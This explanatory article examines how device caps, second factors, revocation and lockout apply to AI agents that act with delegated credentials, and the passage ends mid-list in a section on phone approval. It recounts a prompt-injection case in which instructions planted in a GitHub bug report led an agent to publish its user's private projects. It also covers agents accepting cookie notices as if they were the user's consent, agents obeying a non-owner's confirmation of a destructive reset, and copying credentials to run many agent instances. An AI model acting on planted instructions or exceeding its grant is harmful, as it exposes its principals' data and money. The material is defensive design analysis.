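# Access controls on AI agents that use delegated credentials: device limits, second factors, revocation and lockout

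## Delegated credentials and the four controls

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions in other systems to reach a goal. To read mail or pay a bill through an account that belongs to a person or firm, the agent needs a credential that the system accepts. Often it uses the account holder's own password, a browser where she is already signed in, or a key stored in a settings file.

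Sites have long restricted how people use their accounts. A video site may cap the number of devices on one subscription, a bank asks for a code from the customer's phone, an employer cancels the access of someone who leaves, and a sign-in page stops accepting passwords after several wrong ones. Engineers built these four controls for human users, and each depends on a fact about humans. If that fact is not true of an agent, the control can keep running but limit very little.

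In a hypothetical case, Dana is a bookkeeper at a small firm. Supplier invoices arrive in her mailbox, and she used to open each one, check it and pay it in the firm's bank portal. She now has an agent do all of this, and it pays about 40 invoices a day. The agent uses a mailbox that belongs to Dana and money that belongs to the firm, but no one is stealing.

### Credentials, authentication and authorization

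A credential is anything that a person or program can possess or use to make a service accept a request. The service is the site or system that holds the account. Passwords, keys and session cookies are all credentials. A session cookie is a string that a site stores in a browser after sign-in so that the person doesn't have to retype her password on every page. A delegated credential is one that an agent uses to exercise authority belonging to a person or firm.

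When a request arrives, the service must establish who is acting (authentication) and determine what that party may do (authorization). The bank portal authenticates Dana by checking her password, and it determines her authorization by looking up that she may pay suppliers but may not open a new account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds auditability, which means that everyone involved can check afterwards that the claims and credentials are unaltered.

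The portal can get by with assuming that a human user who signs in is also the one acting, but an agent acts with someone else's credentials. South and colleagues want an outside service to be able to verify three facts: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular human, and that the agent has permission for the action it is attempting. A correct password establishes only that whoever entered it knows Dana's password.

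Dana is also allowed to do more than she has asked the agent to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for everything a party may reach or bring about, and "grant" for the part of it that a user hands to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. Dana's authority in the portal includes changing a supplier's account number and downloading last year's statements, but her grant is only to pay the invoices that come in. This difference matters less with a conventional program, because a programmer fixed the sequence of calls in advance. An agent picks its own route to the goal, and a different route may need different access. Zhou and Zhang note that permission for one route need not cover another, and that access to a document does not imply permission to send it to somebody else.

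### Signing in as Dana

The simplest way to give the agent access to the bank is to give it Dana's password. She types it into the agent's settings or saves it in the browser that the agent operates. The agent opens the sign-in page and submits her username and password. The portal checks them against its records and places a session cookie in the agent's browser. The browser sends that cookie with every later request, so the portal treats each request as Dana's.

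In impersonation, the agent uses the person's own credential, which doesn't show the service that an agent is acting. When Dana's agent pays 40 invoices, the bank's log records Dana signing in and paying them. The log may also show an unfamiliar network address or forms filled in within half a second, which might lead the bank's staff to guess that software is involved.

Harm can occur without an attacker. South and colleagues describe a hypothetical physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with her ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it writes its diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat that it did not use all the available information, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had been able to identify the user as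 an agent, it could have flagged the video for a human.

The problems with sharing passwords with outside software were known well before language models. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists them, and they all apply equally to Dana's agent. The outside program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far broader access than its job requires, and the owner cannot limit that access to part of the account or to a set period. The owner can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of those programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

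### Granting a token

Hardt's document defines OAuth 2.0, the standard that most large sites now use to avoid password sharing. The outside program receives an access token instead of the password. The token is a short string, usually valid for a limited time, that lets its holder use stated functions of a service. The identity provider, which OAuth calls an authorization server, issues the token. If Dana's mail provider supports OAuth, the grant runs as follows.

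1. The agent's software sends Dana's browser to the mail provider's identity provider, with a request that names the software and the access it wants, for instance to read mail.
2. Dana signs in there herself and approves the request. Her password goes to the identity provider and never to the agent.
3. The identity provider sends her browser back to the agent's software with a single-purpose code.
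4. The software trades the code for an access token. In current practice it must also prove that it is the program that began the request. It does so with a random value that it made up at the start, of which it had so far sent only a derived form. A thief who intercepts the code lacks the original value and cannot redeem the code.
5. The software attaches the token to each request, and the mailbox checks the token before it answers.

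The identity provider may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens after the old one expires, even when Dana is not present.

The mail provider can see somewhat more when an agent uses a token than when it uses Dana's password. The token belongs to Dana's account, and the provider also knows which registered program requested it, so it can list that program for Dana and let her remove it without changing her password. But the registration does not identify the program as an AI agent, and it need not distinguish one running copy from another. A downstream service may not even be able to tell which program requested the token, because a token can omit the program's identifier.

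### Naming both parties

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the further step needed to get a token that names both Dana and the agent. In this step, a program gives one token to an identity provider and gets a different one back. The standard also provides the usual definitions of impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the party that acts is "indistinguishable" from the party it represents, within whatever rights the token covers. Under delegation, it keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting as a representative.

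Suppose that Dana's bank supported this. The agent's software would send two tokens to the bank's identity provider. The subject token stands for the person on whose behalf the request comes, here Dana. The actor token stands for the party that will do the acting, here the agent. The identity provider checks that both are valid. It can also check that the pairing is legitimate, because the subject token may contain a statement that this particular agent is allowed to act for Dana. If everything is in order, it issues a new token, whose contents would look roughly like this:

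```
{
  "aud":   "https://bank.example",
  "exp":   1791370800,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub":   "dana@firm.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent@firm.example" }
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the service that accepts the token, "exp" gives the time it expires, and "scope" lists the functions it covers. "Sub" identifies the subject, Dana, and "act" identifies the actor, the agent. This is delegation in the strict sense, in which the agent uses a credential that names both the person and the agent. The bank can now distinguish in its log between payments Dana made and those the agent made for her, and it could apply different rules to each.

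Without the "act" line, the token again lets the agent impersonate the user, even though the user has not shared a password. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a program presents a subject token but no actor token, and receives a token that names only the person and is valid for an hour. Token exchange alone therefore does not ensure that a service can tell an agent from its user. Even when a program sends both tokens, the identity provider's policy determines whether the resulting token names both parties.

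The standard also covers chains of delegation. If Dana's agent passes a payment to a second program, the new token can nest one "act" entry inside another, with the current actor on the outside and earlier ones within. The service may base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, since earlier actors are listed just for information. Under the standard, a bank therefore could not refuse the payment only because it distrusts the first agent in the chain.

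An "act" entry also doesn't specify what kind of actor it names. In the standard's own example, the actor is an account called "admin", which could belong to a person or an agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, points out that existing specifications define neither a consistent way to represent such actors across the common token formats nor a way to classify them. So although an "act" entry can name an agent, two services may fill it in differently.

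South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that this kind of explicit delegation should replace impersonation, and reports that agents currently often act indistinguishably from users. The goal is hard to dispute, but an agent that operates a web page through a browser, as a person would, bypasses the programming interfaces where services check tokens. Even if Dana's bank fully supported token exchange, an agent could still use her password on the ordinary sign-in page.

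### The four controls

Each of the four controls answers a narrow question about a credential or an attempt to use one.

| Control | What it counts or checks | When it acts | Fact about people on which it relies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device cap | Devices registered to the account | When someone adds a device | A person uses few devices |
| Second factor | Proof that the person is present | At sign-in, or before a particular action | A person has one body and limited attention |
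| Revocation | Whether the credential is still valid | When the service next checks the credential | A person acts slowly |
| Lockout | Failed sign-in attempts | After a set number of failures | An honest person forgets occasionally |

A device cap is the maximum number of devices that an account may have registered at once. A service registers a device by recording it, or a key held on it, as allowed to use the account. A cap of five would leave room for Dana's laptop, phone and perhaps an old tablet, but it would limit how widely her account could be shared around an office.

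A second factor is a different kind of proof from the first, such as possession of a phone in addition to knowledge of a password. A service may require it at sign-in or during a session, for example before a large payment. A check during a session is known as a step-up. Both kinds of check rely on a person holding the phone and reading the prompt before tapping it.

Revocation ends a credential's validity before it expires. If Dana leaves the firm at noon and an administrator cancels her access at 12:05, the bank portal refuses her the next time it checks her credential. The delay is tolerable for a person, who can make only a limited number of payments in the meantime. Expiry also ends a credential's validity, later but without anyone having to decide, so a token's lifetime also limits the harm its holder can do.

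Lockout blocks further sign-in attempts after a set number of failures, for a time or until a reset. Guessing a password takes many more attempts than the few an owner makes when she has forgotten it, so a threshold between the two stops the guesser and usually doesn't lock out the owner. Throttling is a gentler variant that slows attempts down without blocking them.

None of the four controls checks what the user of the account is trying to do. Scope limits the available actions to the functions and data that a token covers. A token with the scope to read mail cannot pay an invoice, however many devices and second factors are used with it. A token with the scope to make payments can be used to pay the wrong supplier even when all four controls are satisfied: the device is registered, Dana has confirmed her presence, the credential is valid and nobody has mistyped anything. Scope does not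 determine who holds the token or for how long, and a scope of "payments" covers the four-thousandth payment of the day as well as the first. The step-up is the control most like scope, since it applies to a single action, but it only checks that Dana is present when the action happens and does not change the set of actions open to the token.

Scopes are also easy to make too wide. Jones and colleagues warn that when a program requests one token for several services, it gets every requested scope at every service (the Cartesian product of scopes and services). If Dana's agent requested one token with "read" and "write" scopes for both her mailbox and the bank, it would hold four rights, including write access to her mailbox, which the task doesn't need.

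*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which somebody planted instructions in a public bug report on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. An agent that read the report then opened its user's private projects and published their contents. Its token covered every project the user could reach. The token was genuine, its owner had supplied it, and the agent made no failed attempts. A narrower scope would have limited the damage. The four controls probably would not have, unless the service had asked a person to approve the publication itself.

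### How agents get access in practice

The best-known figures on this are for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, introduced by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to a tool or data source. For example, one might offer an agent the functions "search mail" and "open attachment" and pass the agent's requests to Dana's mail provider.

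Ganesan cites a count of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, about 88% of which need a credential. Only 8.5% use OAuth, while 53% rely on a static API key or personal access token. An API key is a string that gives a program access to a service. A personal access token is similar but carries the access of a particular user. A static key or token stays the same until somebody replaces it. Ganesan cites a news release in which Astrix, a security company, summarizes *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study by one of its researchers, Skverer (2025).

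The original study is more tentative than the later citations. Skverer found 5,205 distinct repositories, the folders in which programmers publish a project, on GitHub. About 30% of them did not contain a real MCP server, leaving roughly 3,600 to 3,800 that did. He had a language model classify each project's README, the page of instructions for human readers, but neither he nor the model examined the code. He says the model probably misjudged in many cases whether a server needs credentials at all, and it listed the credential type as unknown for 26.4% of servers.

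The shares for static credentials, OAuth and unknown add up to 88%, the share of servers that require credentials, so the unknowns seem to belong to that group. If all of them used OAuth, its share would rise from 8.5% to about 35%, still well below the 53% with static keys. Without the unknowns, static credentials account for about 86% of the servers whose type the model could identify. The ranking therefore looks reliable, but the true OAuth share could be well above 8.5%. Astrix sells tools for managing such credentials and released one with the study, so it had reasons to want an alarming result. Still, the direction of the finding is what one would expect from the way people build these servers. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of the services behind them do not support OAuth, so their users have to supply a long-term key.

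Newer measurements, taken on running servers, give quite different numbers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the open internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers and found no OAuth on 91.8% of them. Differences between the samples explain some of the spread, and hosting companies' defaults apparently explain some too. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no servers on Smithery, a platform that puts a sign-in step in front of every server it hosts, were open to anyone, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere.

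But the studies of live servers and Skverer's study also measure different things. An agent's request makes two hops, first to the MCP server and then to the service that holds the account. Zhou and colleagues tested the first hop. Skverer looked mainly at the second, and specifically at the credential the server uses to reach GitHub or a mailbox. The protocol's rules have focused on the first hop. They had no authentication requirement in November 2024, and in March 2025 they made OAuth the mandatory framework for connections over the web. For the second hop, South reported in October 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardized how a server should identify itself to the service behind it, and that developers often improvised. An agent can therefore go through a careful OAuth grant to reach an MCP server that then opens Dana's mailbox with a key somebody pasted into a file a year ago.

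Such files leak. Ganesan cites a survey by the security company GitGuardian that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid. In an August 2026 post, the US standards institute NIST warned against returning to shared credentials and static tokens, which it said revive weaknesses that access management specialists have spent decades trying to remove. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post.

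Device limits, second factors and lockout act at sign-in, as the table shows. Static keys are common, and a program that presents one normally skips the sign-in page. Unless the service has built separate checks for keys, it registers no device, asks for no second factor and has no wrong passwords to count. Revocation is then the only one of the four controls that can affect the agent, and somebody has to remember that the key exists in order to revoke it.

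## Limits on the number of registered devices

An agent that presents a static key usually bypasses device registration. But when an agent signs in through a web page or an app, the service can later recognize the browser or device it used and count it toward a limit. If Dana's bank allows her five registered devices and already has five on record, it will refuse a sixth or drop one of the five, depending on its rules.

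### What a service recognizes

The record may refer to a key, a cookie or a link to a phone, and some of these are easier to copy than others.

With a hardware-bound key, the device generates a pair of keys in a security chip and sends the public key to the service. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random value, and the chip signs it with the private key, which never leaves the chip. The service then checks the signature with the public key. If Dana copied every file on her laptop to another machine, that machine still couldn't produce the signature.

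A remembered browser offers much weaker evidence. After Dana signs in, the site stores a long-lived cookie in her browser and treats any browser that presents that cookie as the same one. The cookie is ordinary data, so a program that can read the browser's files can copy it and use it elsewhere. Conversely, a browser that starts with empty storage looks like a new device, even if Dana has often signed in from the same machine.

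Linking a messaging device requires approval from another device. On WhatsApp, the owner uses her main phone to approve a companion, such as a browser on her laptop. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the companion can then keep working while the phone is offline.

A cap on simultaneous sessions differs from a cap on registered devices. Suppose a video service allows five registered devices and two streams at once. The device cap keeps a sixth television off the account even if nobody is watching, while the session cap blocks a third stream even if it comes from a registered television. For an agent, the number of simultaneous sessions is closer to what one would want to limit, but the service must be able to tell sessions apart, and two copies of an agent that share one cookie may look like a single session.

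### Caps in use

Microsoft Entra ID, an identity provider that many firms use to manage employees' accounts, limits each user to 50 devices by default. An administrator can raise the limit to 100 or choose "Unlimited". A user who reaches the limit can't add a device until someone removes one. The limit doesn't count "hybrid joined" devices, which belong both to Entra and to a directory the firm runs itself.

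Security advice on how many devices a user may register varies widely. Tenable's *5.1.4.2 (L1) Ensure the maximum number of devices per user is limited*, a configuration check from a security company, recommends 20 or fewer, partly because a high limit lets attackers register several devices that look legitimate. ASD's *Device settings*, a template from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, sets the limit to "Unlimited".

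WhatsApp has a much lower cap of four linked devices, not counting the main phone, according to Notebookcheck. Outside software can use one of the four. *How many devices can I link to my WhatsApp Coexistence account*, a help page from ChatDaddy, which sells a messaging service for businesses, says that its service does. That connection counts as one device, however many people or programs use it.

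Lowering a cap may also do less than an administrator expects, because the limit applies only when someone registers a device. An account over the new limit can't add another device but keeps the ones it has. In 2021, a user named RiaanSmith asked on Microsoft's support forum about an account with 170 registered devices. David Maiolo, whom the forum labels a former employee, replied that all 170 should keep working.

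### From devices to copies

The argument that a device cap limits an agent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent can act only from a registered device.
2. Each running copy of the agent needs its own registration.
3. Therefore the number of copies cannot exceed the cap.

The first premise is true only if the service requires a registered device for every request, and a service that checks only an access token or an API key does not. Even in Entra, where devices can be registered, a firm has to write an access rule to require a recognized device for a given resource. An agent can reach the firm's other resources from an unregistered machine.

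The count also leaves out some devices on which an agent is likely to run. Intune, Microsoft's product for managing a firm's devices, has a separate limit per user, but it doesn't apply to several kinds of automatic enrolment and enrolment by an administrator, because Microsoft considers those devices shared. *Maximum Number of Devices Per User in Azure AD*, a guide for administrators, says that the Entra cap is the only hard limit per user that applies to cloud desktops. A firm that ran its agents on cloud desktops and followed the Australian template would therefore have no limit from either product, apart from Microsoft's general quotas.

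The second premise is weaker still, because many agent sessions can run through one machine. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system designed to allow this. The agent reasons on one host and acts on another, such as the user's computer. The user pairs the computer once to establish its identity, and each run of the agent then receives permission for specified operations there. The system checks device identity and permission separately, so a second run need not require a second pairing. Even without special software, Dana could have 20 browser windows open on her laptop, each with a copy of the agent at work.

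What remains of the argument is a looser bound:

copies ≤ registered devices × sessions per device

With a cap of five devices and machines that can each run 20 agent sessions, at most 100 copies of an agent can run at once. With Entra's default of 50 devices, the maximum is 1,000. Unless the service also limits sessions, the number per device depends on how much memory and processing power somebody is willing to pay for. The maximum applies only if every copy works through a registered device and nobody can use one registration on two machines. A device cap also does not limit how much each copy does, so a single session could still pay several thousand invoices.

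### Dana's agent under a cap of five

Suppose the bank caps Dana's account at five devices and refuses any more until she removes one. Her laptop and phone take two places. The agent runs in the cloud and starts four short sessions a day. Each session opens a browser with empty storage, so the bank registers that browser as a new device. The first three sessions fill the remaining places, so the bank refuses the fourth session that day and all four the next day.

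By then no copy of the agent is running. The three cloud browsers that filled the places no longer exist, but their records still count towards the limit. The cap therefore stops an agent that works in one session at a time, though it would have allowed 20 simultaneous sessions on Dana's laptop. Leftover records can also be a problem in ordinary offices. Microsoft warns that when a firm deletes or retires a device in Intune, a record may stay in Entra and count towards the user's limit until somebody removes it.

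The bank might instead let each registration expire 14 days after its last use. The three free places would then allow three new sessions every 14 days, but the agent needs 56. To allow all of them, the bank would have to free the first session's place by the time the fourth begins, 18 hours later. But a rule that removes any device after 18 idle hours would also remove Dana's laptop every weekend.

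Another possible rule removes the oldest registration to make room for the newest. The table compares it with refusal at the cap.

| Event | Registered afterwards, if the bank refuses at the cap | Registered afterwards, if the bank removes the oldest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent starts | Laptop, phone | Laptop, phone |
| Sessions 1 to 3, first day | Laptop, phone, 1, 2, 3 | Laptop, phone, 1, 2, 3 |
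| Session 4, first day | Laptop, phone, 1, 2, 3 | Phone, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Session 5, second day | Laptop, phone, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Under the second rule the agent never has to stop, but its sessions cut off Dana's access to her own account by the second morning. If she registers the laptop again, five more sessions will displace it in little more than a day. If the bank lets her manage devices only from a registered one, she also can't remove the agent. Removing the least recently used device would work better for her. Her laptop would stay registered through the working week, because no more than three sessions start between one evening and the next morning, but the bank would remove it about a day after she last used it, typically on a Saturday.

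The agent's developer would probably respond to any of these rules by saving the browser's storage and reusing it. The agent would then take one place permanently, Dana would keep hers, and the refusals would stop. But any number of sessions can start from the saved storage, so the developer would control the second factor in the bound.

### Why adding a device is more serious than using one

A registration usually outlasts the session in which someone created it. Suppose an intruder controls Dana's signed-in browser for ten minutes and registers his own machine. If Dana notices something odd and changes her password, his machine keeps its access because it has a separate key, unless the service also cancels registered devices when the password changes. An agent that Dana set up last year and has forgotten would keep its access in the same way.

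Time limits don't necessarily remove a stranger's device. WhatsApp disconnects linked devices if the owner doesn't use her main phone for 14 days. According to Notebookcheck, this protects only against devices on abandoned accounts, since an owner who opens the app daily keeps every linked device connected, including a stranger's. Someone has to notice the extra device and remove it. Revocation can also take time. In Microsoft Entra, a disabled device can keep its access for up to an hour, according to Microsoft's *General FAQ*.

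A service therefore has good reason to demand more proof for adding a device than for using one. Dana might buy a new phone every few years, so a demanding check at registration would rarely inconvenience her, while the same check on every visit would be a nuisance. WhatsApp (2023) describes one such check, in which the owner requests a one-time code on the new device and enters it on her main phone. Entra can also require a second factor at registration. Microsoft recommends this, but the device setting that requires it is off by default.

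If an agent registers a new device for every session, Dana has to approve four registrations a day, each of which looks much like one an intruder might request. If the agent keeps one registration, she approves it once and can judge any later request on its merits. Although reuse removes most of the cap's effect on the number of copies, it makes the check at registration more useful.

### Which copies inherit a registration

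Whether a copy of an agent inherits its registration depends on where the key is stored. Cloud platforms make it easy to copy an agent along with everything around it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the snapshots that one such platform, E2B, offers for its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. A snapshot captures the sandbox's files and memory, including running programs. E2B keeps each snapshot until someone deletes it, and a developer can start several new sandboxes from it.

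A cookie or a key held in software would be in those files or that memory, so every new sandbox would have it. Dana's developer could register one sandbox with the bank, take a snapshot and start each of the day's four sessions from it. The bank would see one familiar device each time, whether the developer started four sessions or 400, though other clues such as network addresses could reveal the difference.

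Copying software does not copy a hardware-bound key. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal and technical controls on agents, applies this to self-replicating agents and argues that even an agent that has taken over a device's operating system could not extract the credential and present it from another host. But the hardware would not stop the agent from running on that device's processor. Hardware keys therefore make the first factor in the bound reliable but do not change the second. A copy on another host might also route its requests through the registered device, much as the paired computers in *Nexus* carry out actions for an agent running elsewhere.

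Services can sometimes detect a copied key with a counter. The device adds one to the counter each time it signs, and the service stores the highest value it has received. For example, if somebody clones the key when the count is 57, the original signs next with 58. When the clone also signs with 58, the service detects that the number has not risen. Ganesan treats this as a sign of cloning and a reason to revoke the credential. The service can detect the clone only once both have signed, and it can't tell from the number alone which is the original, because the original triggers the alarm if the clone signs first.

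No published study appears to have measured how a device cap affects AI agents. In the closest experiment, *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built a system in which a central server issues a temporary key for each delegation and allows each key two owners, the agent and the website. In five trials per condition, the server refused every request from an agent outside the permitted group and every repeated request from an agent that already had the key.

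This limits how often the server issues the key, but not how many programs can have it. To sign in, the agent computes a response from the key and a random number that the website displays. A second program with a copy of the key would compute an equally valid response, but the experiment did not include one. A copied key is useful only for a short time because keys expire. The system gave the most trusted agents two-hour sessions and the least trusted agents five-minute sessions.

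A service could also register agents by name instead of by device. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, the user gives each agent an identifier that contains her username and signs a record of the device, network address and keys the agent will use. The provider can then count agents even if several share a computer. But each agent stores its private keys locally, so the reliability of the count depends on how well that storage is protected.

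### Restored agents

Developers also take snapshots so that they can return an agent to an earlier state after an error. Restoring a snapshot brings back the credentials the agent had then, but doesn't undo what has since happened outside the agent. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested the consequences with a coding agent and simulated services. In one scenario, an agent gets a manager's single-use approval to delete a customer's data, and deletes the data. An employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the approval again, doesn't remember using it, and will use it to delete a different customer's data if the employee asks.

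When the simulated server checked only the approval's signature, it accepted the reused approval in both attempts. When it kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. Two attempts are few, but the result follows almost directly from how the two checks work. The same reasoning applies to a device that Dana has removed. If the bank checks its current list of devices, it rejects a restored agent that uses the old registration. If the bank instead accepts any correctly signed statement that the device is registered, removal has no effect until the statement expires.

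Zheng and colleagues also had the agent make a bank transfer, then restored it to a point before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials. The bank could detect duplicates by their reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number, so the second payment looked new. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. A device cap would not prevent this failure, because one agent on one registered device can make both payments.

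### Dividing authority among copies

A more direct approach would limit what all the copies can do together. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and run as one live copy. The agent produces two successors. Each has harmless changes and passes inspection, so each receives the original's grant. Together they can now spend 200 units and run at the same time, even though each decision was correct on its own.

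Their remedy is to make a fork, in which one agent becomes several, divide the authority instead of duplicating it. A ledger outside the agents' control records what each copy may still do. At a fork, the ledger deactivates the original and activates its successors in a single step, and the successors' allowances may not add up to more than the original had left. Across the whole family, the following must hold at all times:

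amount already spent + allowances of all live copies ≤ original grant

Suppose Dana grants her agent 40 payments for the day. It makes 10 and then forks into two successors, which split the remaining 30, perhaps 18 and 12. If each had inherited all 30, the day's total could have reached 70. The first successor makes 5 payments, which leaves it 13, and Dana's developer then replaces it with that morning's version of the software. The restored version receives a new identity and at most those 13 payments, even though the morning's version had 40. The day's total therefore cannot exceed 10 + 5 + 13 + 12 = 40.

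The general scheme also limits how many live copies may hold a given permission, which is roughly what one might hope a device cap would do. The prototype is stricter and allows only one live copy to hold each permission, so only one of the successors could pay invoices.

If somebody clones a successor without recording it in the ledger, and the clone presents the same identity, the count of live copies would be wrong. But both would draw on the same allowance, so the total of 40 payments should still hold. A budget kept by the service is therefore more reliable than a count of devices, which people can defeat entirely by sharing a cookie.

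Zhu and Wang prove their guarantees under explicit assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through a checkpoint that consults the ledger. As with token exchange, an agent with Dana's password could bypass the ledger by using the bank's ordinary website, unless the bank ran a checkpoint there too. The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases through each of two interfaces, but it does not verify signatures or authenticate the programs that call it. A bank would have to add both checks before it could rely on the identities in the ledger.

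## Second factors and approval of single actions

A ledger can limit Dana's agent to 40 payments a day, but the bank can't tell from the ledger whether Dana has seen any of them. A service that wants evidence that the account's owner is taking part usually asks for a second factor.

### What each factor proves

A password is a knowledge factor. A possession factor shows control of a particular object, such as a phone with a key in its security chip. A code in a text message is weaker evidence of possession, since anyone who reads the code can type it somewhere else. A presence factor, such as a touch, a fingerprint or a face, shows that a person was at the device at that moment. The phone normally checks the fingerprint and sends the service only the result, in a signed message.

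A passkey is a pair of keys that a device makes for one site. It proves that the user has the device and is present, and it ties that proof to the right site. Ganesan explains that the browser supplies the site's address, so a passkey for the bank won't work on a fake copy of the bank's page, even if the copy fools Dana. The signed reply also carries two flags. One records whether somebody made a gesture at the device, and the other records whether the device verified the person.

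Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the security of two factors comes from their independence, meaning that someone who obtains one factor gains no advantage toward the other. If Dana types her password and a one-time code into the same fake page, the two protect her no better than a single factor against the thief who runs that page. The paper proposes a test for agents. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent still couldn't produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that the system then executes.

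### Evidence from human accounts

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google had asked for extra proof because the sign-ins looked suspicious, and the researchers measured how often each of 14 kinds of challenge stopped the attempt. Challenges that relied on the owner's device stopped every attempt by automated bots and over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing. Some questions about things the owner knows stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attempts. According to Google's summary of the research, a code sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attacks and a prompt on the phone stopped 90%.

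The challenges also hindered legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% reached their accounts within a short time.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) estimated how much a second factor lowered the risk of compromise for business accounts, using human reviews of accounts with suspicious activity. The reduction was 99.22% overall and 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The study was observational, and firms that turn on second factors may also be more careful in other ways, but that could hardly explain most of so large a difference.

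In both studies, the attackers were outsiders who didn't have the second factor. The figures show how well a phone keeps out someone who has only the password. They don't apply to a program that the owner has given access.

### The same factor with an agent

Suppose that Dana signs in at nine, types the code from her phone and leaves the open session to the agent. As intended, the code shows that somebody with Dana's phone opened the session. The bank then accepts every later request in that session because of that one code, so a payment at five in the afternoon relies on evidence that is eight hours old. Shorter sessions would make the evidence fresher but interrupt Dana more often. Even a code from a minute ago shows only that she opened a session, not which invoice the agent is paying.

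The bank might send its codes by email instead. Dana's agent already reads her mailbox, because the invoices arrive there, so it can also read the codes. A code then proves only access to the mailbox, and the agent could complete a sign-in while Dana is asleep. The same is true if the agent can read a password vault that also holds her one-time codes. Kodathala and colleagues say more generally that a factor's independence depends on where it is kept and who can operate it. A passkey on the agent's own host is a possession factor in the human sense, but it gives no protection against that agent.

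A click in a browser that an agent operates is also poor evidence that a person approved the action. In *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026), browser agents carried out tasks on mock websites that opened with a cookie notice. When given no instruction about privacy, the agents accepted the cookies in 5,213 (84.5%) of the 6,169 trials in which they explicitly answered the notice. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and a cookie notice matters much less than a bank transfer. But a real site would have recorded each acceptance as the user's consent, although no user had made a choice.

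Asking for approval in the agent's chat has a related weakness, because the agent may not have identified the person answering. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked running agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, who was not the owner.

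In the remaining case, the agent has its own factor, such as a key in a security chip on its host. The bank can then recognize the agent, and a thief can't copy the key, but the key doesn't show that a person took part. If the bank has registered the agent's key as Dana's second factor, the log will record her as present for payments she has never seen. Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built yet, avoids this by replacing the two passkey flags. One new flag means that the agent is acting within the limits its owner set. The other means that a human approved this particular action, and a service accepts it only with a signature from the human's own passkey.

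So a second factor shows that a person took part only if the agent cannot access it, and only for the step at which the service asked for it. To find out whether Dana agrees to a payment, the bank must ask for the second factor at the time of that payment.

### Step-up during a session

The *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023, RFC 9470) is the standard way to ask a user to authenticate again through OAuth. Suppose Dana's agent has an access token for the bank from a sign-in that morning.

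1. The agent's software sends a payment request with the token.
2. The bank decides that Dana's sign-in was too long ago or too weak for this request. It refuses with a specific error, which means that the user's authentication is insufficient, and states what it requires. It can ask for a stronger method, a maximum age for the sign-in, or both.
3. The software sends Dana's browser to the identity provider and passes on those requirements.
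4. Dana proves her identity again, for instance with her passkey.
5. The identity provider issues a new access token, with a record of how and when she did so.
6. The software repeats the payment request with the new token, and the bank checks the record.

The standard gives services and software a common way to negotiate stronger authentication, so each bank doesn't have to invent its own. The new token records that Dana authenticated with a passkey at 14:02, but it contains nothing about the payment that prompted the check. If the bank accepts authentication up to five minutes old, the agent can use the same token for other payments until 14:07, which is enough time for 30 payments at one every ten seconds.

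A bank could require new authentication for every request, so that each authentication covered only one. Even then, Dana would have shown only that she was present. To confirm that she approved the payment, the bank would have to display it to her and tie her answer to it by some other means.

### Approval on a phone

Step-up also assumes that the agent's software can send Dana to a browser. But her agent runs in the cloud and may find an invoice while she is at lunch. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this situation, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets a person answer a request on a different device from the one that made it.

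1. The agent's software contacts the identity provider directly. It names Dana, states the access it wants and can add a short "binding message" for her to read.
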